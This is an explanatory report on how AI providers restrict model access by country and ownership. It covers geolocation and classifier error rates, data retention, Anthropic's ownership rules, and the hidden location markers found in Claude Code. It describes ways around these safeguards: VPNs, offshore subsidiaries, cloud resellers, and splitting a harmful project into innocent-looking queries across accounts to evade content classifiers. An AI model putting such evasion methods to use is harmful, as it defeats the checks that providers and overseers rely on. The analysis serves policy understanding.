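# Cross-border access restrictions on frontier AI models, their enforcement classifiers, and the risks of over-blocking and data collection

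## How a provider decides who may use a model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. A small number of providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run these models in data centres and sell access to them over the internet. Providers turn away users in some countries and firms with certain owners. For a time in June 2026, an export order barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Providers also refuse some requests regardless of who sends them, such as requests for help building a weapon.

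Providers use automated checks to make most of these decisions, because they receive far too many requests for people to read. The checks use personal data and are sometimes wrong. Over-blocking happens when an error or an overly broad rule blocks a permitted user or a harmless request. The amount of over-blocking, and the amount of data the provider needs to enforce a restriction, depend a good deal on the kind of check.

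### The routes to a hosted model

A trained model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the provider or a cloud company controls. The user sends text to the servers, which compute an answer and send it back.

Most individuals log in to an account through a phone app or a browser. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the provider's servers with a secret key that identifies the paying customer. That customer is often a business with its own users. If the business forwards its users' questions from its server, the provider sees the server's internet address, not the user's. Large organisations may also buy the same model through a cloud company, in which case the provider may not handle the data at all. According to Anthropic's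 *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes data sent through its own API or Microsoft's Foundry service, while Amazon processes data sent through its Bedrock service. Google Cloud offers both arrangements.

A provider can reject a sign-up, revoke a key, agree with a cloud company on who gets the model, or let a customer in but refuse a single request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty mechanisms for governing a model at the moment of use, with evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. All four companies limit access by account and geography, cap request rates and filter content.

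These controls don't work once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without sending the developer a request. The developer can train the model to decline certain questions before release, but anyone who has the weights can undo that with further training. Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

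### Four questions a check can ask

A provider decides who may use a model partly by where the request comes from. It infers the country from location signals such as the internet address, the device's time zone, and the country of the payment card. It then checks whether that country is on its supported-regions list, the published list of places where customers may use the service.

Checking who a person is, or who owns a company, is separate from checking location and requires more intrusive data. A light identity check may need only a phone number. A strict one requires an identity document and perhaps a photograph of the face, or ownership records if the user is a company. An access classifier is an automated check on who or where a user is.

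The provider can also check how an account behaves, using a log of when its requests arrive, how many there are and how many addresses they come from. The crudest check is a rate limit. Ansari reports that Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute on its first paid tier and up to 4,000 on its fourth. A subtler check might flag an account that sends requests day and night from thirty addresses. This pattern suggests a reseller, an unauthorised intermediary that buys access where the provider allows it and sells it where the provider does not.

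Finally, a provider can decide based on what the request contains. A content classifier automatically checks the text of a request or an answer, and it needs that text in full. Anthropic filters on its own servers and does not let customers adjust the filter. OpenAI offers a free classifier that developers can call themselves, Amazon sells a configurable filter, and Google lets customers choose how strict to be in each of four categories of harm.

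A user can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth. A biologist in Paris with a verified passport and modest usage may ask a question that resembles a dangerous one. A subsidiary in Paris may send only harmless requests but have an owner whom the provider excludes.

### From internet address to country

The internet address is the easiest location signal for a provider to obtain, because every connection includes one so that the server can reply. *Where are you?*, by APNIC Labs, explains that an internet address has no equivalent of a telephone number's country code. A provider therefore needs a separate map from addresses to places.

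Specialist firms build these maps. They start from the public registries that allot blocks of addresses, which record a country for the organisation holding each block. The organisation may use the addresses elsewhere, so the firms also look for other evidence. They read geofeeds, files in which network operators list where they use each range of addresses. They time how long an address takes to reply, because a very quick reply cannot have come from far away, and they look for airport codes in the names of machines. *Fixing IP Geolocation*, a guide for network operators by DaKnob, reports that some firms also record which country or language visitors choose on websites, or collect GPS positions from cooperating phone apps. The firms combine these hints, which often conflict, into one best guess for each range of addresses.

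Geolocation databases usually identify the right country for ordinary fixed connections. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four widely used databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. The true positions came from measurement devices whose hosts had reported their coordinates and from schools with known locations. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. The median distance errors were 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile ones, but for a country check these matter mainly near borders. Many of the country errors confused neighbours, such as France and Germany, which does not affect a provider that serves both. But two databases also placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

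*Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) gives a looser estimate, putting the country-level accuracy of geofeeds above 95%. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term design, held the workshop in December 2025.

The figure of under 1% describes the easy case. Schools have fixed locations, and Nabi and colleagues discarded addresses that appeared at more than one school or device to exclude private networks and shared connections. Using an address to locate a person becomes unreliable when the two are in different places.

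A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, so the model provider sees that server's address instead of the user's. People use VPNs for privacy and security as well as to get around national blocks, so a VPN address is weak evidence of evasion. Users may not know which country their traffic exits from. In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) collected 221 exit addresses from four commercial VPN services, and 48 (21.7%) failed a test of whether they were in the advertised country. The test was deliberately strict. Half of the failures came from a one-millisecond timing threshold, and some of those servers may have been in the right country.

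The databases are also less accurate for such addresses. IPinfo, which sells one of the databases that Nabi and colleagues tested, measured about 150,000 VPN exits and found that widely used datasets placed roughly 8,000 of them, or around 5%, in the wrong country, according to the copy of its study on HackerNoon. The company advertises its own measurements as the remedy, so it has an interest in reporting a high error rate.

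Travel can cause the same mismatch unintentionally. When a phone roams, the foreign network often sends the phone's traffic back to the operator that issued the SIM, and that operator assigns the internet address. This arrangement is called home-routed roaming. Jang, Varvello and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Airalo Ecosystem*, found that phones in China, Japan, Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates appeared to be in Singapore when they used eSIMs (downloadable SIMs) from the travel company Airalo, because a Singaporean operator had issued them. Motallebighomi, Veara and colleagues (2025), in *eSIMplicity or eSIMplification?*, bought travel eSIMs from 25 companies and used them in the United States. Ten gave the phone a foreign address, and two of those addresses were in China, including one from an eSIM sold by an Irish company. A provider that blocks China by internet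 address alone would therefore admit a traveller in China whose eSIM gives a Singaporean address and block a user in the United States whose eSIM gives a Chinese one.

When a company routes all staff through one gateway, an employee in Madrid seems to be at head office in another country. Satellite customers can also appear to be in the wrong country. APNIC Labs notes that many French customers of Starlink join the public internet in Germany, Italy or Britain. Iyengar and colleagues report that when a network in Asia sells a block of IP addresses to one in Europe, some location databases continue to list the block in Asia for weeks or months.

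The workshop participants said that such data "cannot be relied on" for security. A provider can add other location signals to catch what the address misses, but each one reveals more about the user and is sometimes wrong. An emigrant's bank card points to their old country, and a laptop may keep its home time zone on a trip.

### How often a flag is right

A claim that a classifier is "99% accurate" is little help in working out how many of the users it blocks should have been blocked, which requires four quantities.

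The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. For an access classifier, read "barred" for "harmful". A false positive is a permitted user or harmless request that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that meet this fate. Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases and more harmless ones with them. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all cases that are harmful to begin with. Then:

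share of flags that are correct = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The top of the fraction is the harmful cases that the classifier flags. The bottom is everything it flags.

A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the 10,098 flagged sessions are harmful. The table shows results for the same classifier at higher base rates of harmful sessions.

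| Base rate | Harmful sessions | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | about 92% |

A lower base rate means fewer harmful sessions to detect, but the number of false flags barely changes. For half the flags to be correct at the lowest base rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 10,000.

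A 1% false-positive rate also adds up for individual users. If errors fell at random, someone with 100 harmless sessions would have a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. In practice, errors are concentrated among certain users. A virologist whose ordinary questions look like dangerous ones may be flagged every week, while most people never notice the classifier.

The provider can reduce false flags by running a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep 98 of the 99 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so roughly half of the remaining flags would be right. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a question that misleads one classifier will often mislead another. The provider can also look where the base rate is higher, for instance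 among accounts that share a payment card with one it has already banned, though it needs records to find them.

### What the provider keeps

Retention is the storage of prompts and outputs after the provider has answered. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to look for abuse for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not retain a customer's prompts and outputs, subject to stated exceptions. Anthropic grants ZDR to organisations on request, but not for its consumer apps. It requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, which ZDR does not cover unless Anthropic expressly agrees.

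Zero data retention (ZDR) does not switch off content classifiers. The text still passes through the provider's servers, where a classifier can examine it and block it before anything is stored. However, the provider can't compare the text of requests over time. If someone divides a harmful project into forty innocent-looking questions and spreads them over two weeks and ten accounts, each question passes on its own, and the provider has no stored text that would reveal the pattern. It may still have billing records, but these show only how much each account used, not the content of its requests. If the customer uses the model through Amazon Bedrock, any retained text stays in Amazon's environment.

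Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and it may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session. A false positive can therefore lead to a harmless session being stored, as well as an answer being refused. If the invented provider above had the same exception and used it for every flag, it would store 10,098 sessions, of which 9,999 would be harmless.

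## Country lists and the ownership rule

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of supported regions and refuse service in any country not on it. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, names eleven countries missing from Anthropic's list in November 2026: Russia, China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. OpenAI's and Google's lists differ from Anthropic's in places. In 2025 both left out mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but OpenAI served Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen.

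For individuals, the list restricts access by location. In mid-2025 Anthropic offered its Claude.ai chatbot only to customers physically located in a supported region, and its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply the list to every individual user. A Belarusian who lives in Paris therefore has access, but a French tourist loses it while visiting Minsk.

These limits also apply to other companies' products that use the models. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several providers, refers users to the three providers' lists, according to a copy of its June 2026 documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). Users can enter their own API key, but their requests may still fail if the provider blocks their region.

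### Sanctions, foreign law and company choice

US law explains only some of the omissions from Anthropic's list. The United States has long embargoed Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and an American company needs a licence or an exemption to sell almost anything there. In Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, US sanctions target named groups, officials and businesses rather than the whole population. OpenAI served all three, which suggests that Anthropic could lawfully have done so too. Syria was still missing from Anthropic's list more than a year after Washington ended its general sanctions programme there in mid-2025.

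The list also divides Ukraine. Anthropic leaves out Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, according to Life.ru's *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа* (2026), an article on a state-funded Russian news site. US embargoes cover Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, but not Kherson or Zaporizhzhia. If Anthropic follows the regional boundaries, it also excludes people in any parts of these regions that Ukraine governs. A boundary inside a country is also harder to enforce than a national border. The location errors that Nabi and colleagues found on mobile networks, typically around 200 km, rarely put a phone in the wrong country, but they could easily make a phone in the city of Dnipro appear to be in the neighbouring Zaporizhzhia region.

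No US embargo covers China as a whole. Chinese law is part of the obstacle to access there, because it requires public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* describes Claude and ChatGPT as officially blocked in China, though people still reach them through VPNs. But these rules didn't stop Microsoft from selling Chinese businesses access to OpenAI's models from servers abroad, even after OpenAI itself had shut Chinese developers out.

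### OpenAI's cut-off in July 2024

OpenAI had never supported access from China, but many developers there used its API anyway, often through proxies. In June 2024 it emailed developers whose traffic came from unsupported places and warned that it would take further steps to block that traffic from 9 July. Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, responded by offering free credits and help to developers who switched to their models. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) links the absence of OpenAI's products to the growth of such domestic models.

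The block applied to OpenAI's own servers. Microsoft sold the same models through its Azure cloud under separate contracts and said nothing had changed for its Chinese customers. Eligible companies could keep using the models from Azure data centres outside mainland China. A Hangzhou start-up that lost its OpenAI key could therefore buy the same model from Microsoft if it qualified.

Anthropic's contracts were stricter about access through cloud services. Its terms for Google's Vertex (Anthropic, 2024) already restricted customers and their users to supported countries. But the rule was still based on location, so a Chinese company could comply by registering a subsidiary in Singapore and buying access there.

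### The 50% rule of September 2025

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally closed this route by barring organisations that are controlled, through their ownership, from regions where Anthropic does not sell, wherever those organisations operate. If companies with their headquarters in unsupported regions hold more than 50% of an organisation, whether directly or through other firms, the ban covers it. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese owned entities* (2025) quotes a commentator who called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

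Anthropic's main argument was that the law in places like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies find this hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. Such a company could use Claude to build applications that end up serving an adversary's military. It could also use Claude to speed up its own AI development, for instance through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and then compete with companies in the United States and allied countries.

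These are mostly claims about what such companies could do. The announcement reports that companies from restricted regions were using subsidiaries to gain access, but it describes no case of a government forcing one to hand over data from Claude. The concern about competition is also partly commercial, although the rule costs Anthropic sales. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the effect on Anthropic's global revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

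### Counting a chain of owners

Suppose a software company in Hangzhou owns all of a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary passes every location check because its internet address, bank card and staff are Singaporean. The ownership rule still bars it because its parent company is headquartered in an unsupported region.

With two steps of ownership, the answer depends on how one counts. Say the Hangzhou company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a design studio in Jakarta. Multiplying the stakes (0.6 × 0.6) gives the Hangzhou company 36% of the studio, so the studio is eligible. Counting link by link bars the studio, because the Hangzhou company has a majority of the holding company and the holding company has a majority of the studio.

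Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to count indirect ownership. Counting link by link fits its stated purpose better, since a majority shareholder can usually choose a company's directors, and those directors decide how the company votes its shares in the next company down the chain. The US Treasury counts this way when it extends sanctions to companies owned by sanctioned people, although its threshold is 50% or more and Anthropic's is more than 50%.

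| Who owns the customer | Share held from China | Majority at every link? | Effect of the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou company owns 100% | 100% | Yes | Barred |
| Hangzhou company owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 70% | 56% | Yes | Barred |
| Hangzhou company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% | 36% | Yes | Barred if counted link by link |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies own 30% each | 60% together | No | Barred if Anthropic adds the stakes |
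| Hangzhou company owns exactly 50% | 50% | No | Barred only if it has control some other way |

The announcement sets out no procedure for proving ownership either. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and use of the service. The Jakarta studio would probably start with its own share register, which names the holding company. That would not be enough, because the holding company is in Singapore, a supported country, and may itself be owned from elsewhere. The studio would also need the holding company's register and evidence of where that company's largest shareholder has its headquarters. To rule out control by other means, it might have to produce shareholder agreements and any rights to appoint directors.

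Much of this information concerns investors who have never used Claude, and the studio may not have it. If the holding company were in the British Virgin Islands, the public registry would not show its shareholders, and the studio would have to ask its parent for private records. An owner who wants to hide can put the shares in someone else's name, so the paperwork is the greatest burden for customers who answer honestly.

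### Subsidiaries and cloud accounts in 2026

According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that the 2025 rule could affect. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that TikTok's creator ByteDance and the payments company Ant Group had used overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs to get around the restrictions. Anthropic was stepping up its detection in response. If the reports are right, the rule had not shut out two of its most obvious targets ten months after it took effect.

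The cloud route is especially hard for Anthropic to police. Anthropic's ban covers cloud customers, and its *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. But the cloud company usually opens the account and sends the bills, so it is better placed to find out who owns the customer. Ansari discusses proposals to make cloud companies check their customers' identities, much as banks do. Those proposals were meant for large, identifiable customers who book long computing jobs to train models. Nobody has worked out how such checks would operate for everyday use of a model, which involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. A check at sign-up would avoid examining each request, but it would miss a later sale of the customer's company.

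The Commercial Terms also hold a customer's own users to the supported-regions list. A French firm that builds a translation app on Claude must therefore turn away users in Belarus. Anthropic may not see those users' IP addresses, so it relies on the firm to block them.

OpenAI has shifted more of the vetting to intermediaries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), from 20 November 2026 OpenAI reviews third-party platforms that connect users directly to its models, including routers and gateways, which pass requests to one or more models. These partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

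Under the Commercial Terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of its users, has broken the regional policy. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but it accepts no liability for losses from the suspension. Ending the contract over a breach requires 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the problem, but suspension has no such waiting period. A wrongly suspected company could therefore lose access while it collects its shareholders' documents.

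### The policy in force from 12 November 2026

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised policy that would take effect on 12 November, and described most of the changes as clarifications. Many Russian outlets reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies. *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), from the independent Russian news organisation Meduza, found the November supported-regions page identical to the version dated 12 May. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) also says that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The newspaper adds that, before its stock-market listing, Anthropic wanted to stop earning revenue from customers who break its rules. Neither Meduza nor EconoTimes reports this explanation.

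The policy is nonetheless broader than the example Anthropic gave in September 2025, which mentioned only companies as owners. According to EconoTimes, it covers entities incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and entities that people or organisations there control or majority-own. It now clearly covers a Singaporean company owned by an individual in Shanghai. Kommersant lists the affected products as Claude.ai, the coding tool Claude Code, the API, and models sold through cloud platforms and resellers.

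The policy also covers employees. According to Meduza's summary, neither a company registered in an unsupported region nor its staff may use Claude, even if the staff are in a supported region. Kommersant says the restriction extends to employees of any citizenship at companies under Russian control. By that account, a Serbian accountant in Belgrade who works for a Russian-owned bank could not use Claude at work. None of these accounts makes clear whether she could keep a personal subscription for use at home.

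The accounts also differ on which owners count. EconoTimes refers to people in unsupported regions, and Meduza to people from them. A Russian engineer who emigrated to Berlin and founded a company there would be eligible on the first reading and might be barred on the second. The difference also determines whether Anthropic needs to know an owner's address or nationality.

### Harmless users behind the line

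Even a perfect access classifier would over-block under these rules, because they cover many people who pose no particular risk. When Anthropic announced the ownership rule, Geely of Hangzhou held more than three quarters of Volvo Cars, and Tencent of Shenzhen owned all of Riot Games, the Los Angeles maker of *League of Legends*. On a literal reading, the rule bars both subsidiaries, so a Volvo engineer in Gothenburg could not get help with a spreadsheet. The announcement makes no exception for harmless uses or for subsidiaries that operate independently.

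Researchers can run into the same problem. Sputnik describes the staff restriction as covering any organisation registered or headquartered outside the supported regions, which would include a university. A mathematician on sabbatical in Paris from a Beijing university might then be ineligible because of her employer, while a self-employed Chinese citizen living in Paris would be eligible.

Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion is a serious one for companies. If a government can make a parent company demand its subsidiary's data, the Gothenburg engineer's good intentions offer little protection. But majority ownership is a rough guide to that danger. An American manufacturer with a large factory in Shanghai passes the ownership test, even though it also has staff and records within reach of the Chinese authorities. The argument is weaker still for an employee's private account. A government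 might pressure that employee, but it could also pressure a self-employed citizen abroad whose family still lives at home, and the rule allows that person access.

A narrower rule could admit subsidiaries that keep their data and management separate from the parent, but Anthropic would have to examine how each company is run as well as who owns it. The broad rule excludes more harmless companies but requires less information about each one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released no total for account closures by 12 November, so outsiders can't judge how well it has handled this trade-off.

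People who live in an unsupported country cannot qualify, even if they oppose its government. An Iranian journalist who wants to translate foreign news is excluded just like an official of the state broadcaster. US sanctions law is more permissive. Since 2022, a Treasury licence has let companies offer Iranians many online services, including automated translation, partly to help them get around state censorship. The licence does not mention AI chatbots, so a provider relying on it would face some legal uncertainty.

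Sanctions checks were blocking the wrong people well before they were applied to AI chatbots. In December 2018 the workplace messaging service Slack closed the accounts of people with past links to Iran, including some who lived in Canada, the United States and Europe. Several had only visited the country. Slack said it had updated its location system, which relied on internet addresses, and had not selected anyone by nationality or ethnicity. A login during a family visit had in effect marked the account holder as a resident of a sanctioned country. Slack apologised, restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake, and said it would in future block connections from sanctioned countries without closing travellers' accounts.

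## The hidden location markers in Claude Code

Claude Code is a tool that developers install on their computers to write and edit software with Anthropic's models. For about three months in 2026, it changed the punctuation of one sentence in some users' requests, depending on the user's time zone and the server that relayed the request. Anthropic used these changes to recover some of the location information it loses when requests arrive through another company's server.

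Claude Code normally sends requests directly to Anthropic, but users can enter a custom address in the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting. Anthropic's reference page for the tool, *Environment variables*, lists request routing among the things users can configure. Companies use a custom address to pass their staff's requests through a gateway, a server of their own that controls budgets, logs use or filters out confidential data. Resellers use the same setting to send customers' requests to their own servers.

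### How developers found the code

A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, was the first to describe the code publicly. According to KOCPC's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism*, this user took Claude Code apart after noticing that it switched off its Remote Control feature behind a proxy. Thereallo (2026), a pseudonymous web developer, published a readable version of the code from release 2.1.196 on 30 June in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*.

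Others soon checked the finding. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared older releases and found an ordinary date in 2.1.90 and the new function in 2.1.91. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) dates 2.1.91 to 2 April. The security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in three releases from late June, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026).

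### Three answers in one sentence

If the custom address was missing or pointed to Anthropic's own server, the program wrote an ordinary date and made no further checks. Otherwise, it checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two zones for mainland China.

It then compared the server's name with two lists. The first had 147 domains, and a server matched if its name was on the list or ended in a listed domain. The first entry was "cn", which covers every address ending in .cn. Other entries belonged to large Chinese companies such as Baidu and ByteDance, or looked like resellers' sites. The second list had eleven keywords associated with Chinese AI developers and their cloud services, including "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu". A server matched if its name contained any of these keywords.

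Anthropic had scrambled both lists with Base64 and XOR, two simple, reversible operations. This hid the names from a casual text search, but Thereallo could decode them with a few lines of code.

Claude Code wrote the results into the sentence that gives the date in the system prompt, the instructions and background information it sends to the model along with the user's request. If the time zone was Chinese, Claude Code changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. The two list checks determined which of four characters that look like an apostrophe it used. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is a form of steganography.

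| Server name matches | Character in "Today's" | Time zone outside mainland China | Shanghai or Urumqi time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | Plain apostrophe (U+0027) | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| Domain list only | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| Keyword list only | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
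| Both lists | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

Four characters and two date formats give eight combinations, or three bits of information. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026), an analysis by a security company, reaches the same total. The published code supports this count, because it checks the time zone and each list separately, and a server can match both lists. The domain moonshot.ai does so because it is on the domain list and also contains a keyword. Schmalbach ran a local copy of the function with five settings, and the output matched the table each time.

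However, only seven of the eight combinations are marks. The top left cell is identical to the sentence that Claude Code writes when there is no custom address, so Anthropic could not use it to distinguish a Danish company's gateway from a direct connection. Anthropic also could not detect someone in Shanghai who connected directly, because the program stopped before checking the time zone. The code required a custom address first, and a listed server was then enough to produce a mark in any time zone, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) describes the Chinese time zone as the trigger.

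### Permitted users with a mark, barred users without one

As an access classifier, the code used weak evidence of where someone was. If a freelancer from Shanghai spent a month in Lisbon, where she is allowed to use Claude, but left her laptop on Shanghai time and worked through a custom address, the code would write her dates with slashes. The same would happen to an emigrant in Toronto who keeps a computer on Shanghai time for calls with clients.

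A company could get a mark because of its server's name. If a German manufacturer's Chinese IT department ran the gateway for the whole group at an address ending in .cn, engineers in Stuttgart would have matched the domain list. The keyword check could also mark companies with no connection to China. "Moonshot" is a common name for an ambitious project, and "minimax", another keyword, is a standard method in game theory. An American start-up with a gateway at moonshot.example.com would have received the same apostrophe as a customer of DeepSeek.

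The code supports a narrower criticism than Thereallo's argument that the feature mostly punished ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. The feature checked everyone with a custom address, but most company gateways outside China would match neither list and produce an unmarked sentence. There is also no public evidence that a mark led to any punishment.

Many barred users would have gone unmarked too. The Decoder reports that many developers in China get access with foreign phone numbers and credit cards. If they connected directly, the program never checked them. Schmalbach found no IP address lookup and no test for a VPN. The time zone check also did not cover the other countries where Anthropic refuses service, so a user in Tehran or Minsk would get a mark only if the server's name matched a list. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore, barred since September 2025 by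 the ownership rule, would go unmarked if its gateway had a neutral name and its time zone was Singapore's.

The code was better suited to detecting particular routes. If Alibaba employees sent requests through a server under alibaba-inc.com, the domain list would detect them wherever they were. It would also detect customers of the listed resellers, but a customer in Berlin would get the same apostrophe as one in Beijing unless their time zones distinguished them.

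Even then, Anthropic would see the mark only if the server forwarded the prompt. Some people use Claude Code with another company's model, for instance by pointing it at DeepSeek's servers, and their requests may never reach Anthropic. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News asked what use the "deepseek" keyword could be in that case. Others guessed that an AI lab might collect requests on its own server and pass some on to Claude to record the answers for distillation. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so his test doesn't show how often marked prompts reached Anthropic.

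Anthropic has published no error rate for the markers. Barred users are probably more common among people with custom addresses than among all Claude users, which would make each flag more reliable, but nobody outside Anthropic knows by how much.

Outsiders also don't fully know what Anthropic did with the marks. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, a report by the Chinese security firm Antiy, treats blocking or downgrading based on the marks as an inference, since outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's servers. Given its stated purpose, Anthropic probably read the marks at some point. It could have used them to close accounts, select accounts for review, or only estimate how much traffic came through resellers. Errors would matter far less in an estimate than in decisions to close accounts.

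### A small amount of data, sent in secret

The mark recorded only yes-or-no answers to three questions and did not include the server's name or the exact time zone. Penligent found no evidence that this code uploaded files, stole passwords or let anyone run commands on a user's computer. But the mark was not necessarily anonymous, because the code that Thereallo published also put the user's email address, when the tool had it, into the same background information in plain text.

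On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). A backdoor usually means a concealed way into a system, and none of the published analyses found one in this code. Antiy openly argues from China's national interest and condemns Anthropic's regional restrictions, but even it concluded that the evidence did not justify the word "spyware" and preferred "backdoor risk".

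Most of the critics objected to the concealment. Claude Code can read a developer's files and run commands, so its users have to trust it more than they would an ordinary website. Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious, but wrote that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Anthropic could have sent the same information in a labelled, documented field. A company's security team could then have decided whether to allow it.

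A Hacker News commenter replied that a dishonest gateway could delete or alter a labelled field. If the signal is hidden and changes from time to time, the gateway's operator has to keep examining new releases to find it. This is a good reason to keep the exact mark secret but a weaker reason to tell users nothing, because, as Schmalbach suggests, Anthropic could have disclosed that prompts may include routing information without explaining the code. Such a notice would have alerted some resellers, but the hidden version also put an undisclosed signal in the requests of customers who had done nothing wrong.

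According to Antiy, Anthropic's privacy policy listed the time zone, internet address and device data among the information that Anthropic receives automatically. But a customer who read the policy would not have learned that Claude Code compared server names with a list of Chinese companies, or that it put the result in the prompt.

The documentation for Claude Code separately described telemetry, which covered operational data such as response times and reliability. Penligent reports that this data excluded code and file paths, and that users could turn it off with a setting. The marks travelled in the prompt, and the functions that Thereallo published do not check that setting, so a user who had opted out of telemetry would probably still have sent the marks. Anyone who stored the full prompt, whether Anthropic or a gateway operator, would also have stored the mark.

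The Decoder found no mention of the check in the changelog for release 2.1.91. Anthropic's digest of that week's releases opened with a new feature for operating desktop applications from the command line.

### Anthropic's reply and the removal

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X that the code was an experiment Anthropic had launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced "stronger mitigations" and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". The team had already merged the change to remove the code, he added, and the next day's release should complete the removal.

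The reply fits the contents of the lists, which combine AI labs with apparent resellers. Its March date for the experiment is harder to check because Schmalbach's comparison first finds the code in the April release. The experiment may have begun with internal testing or in some other form. Malwarebytes speculates that the US export order of 12 June prompted the experiment, but release 2.1.91 preceded the order by more than two months. No public evidence supports or contradicts Shihipar's claim that the team already planned to remove the code.

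Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor said why it had not disclosed the mechanism, according to 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*. It also did not immediately answer questions from Ars Technica, according to Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*. After the Chinese warning, Anthropic said that users in China had never had permission to use Claude Code, as Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. That answers the complaint for users in China, but not for permitted customers elsewhere whose gateways the code had checked.

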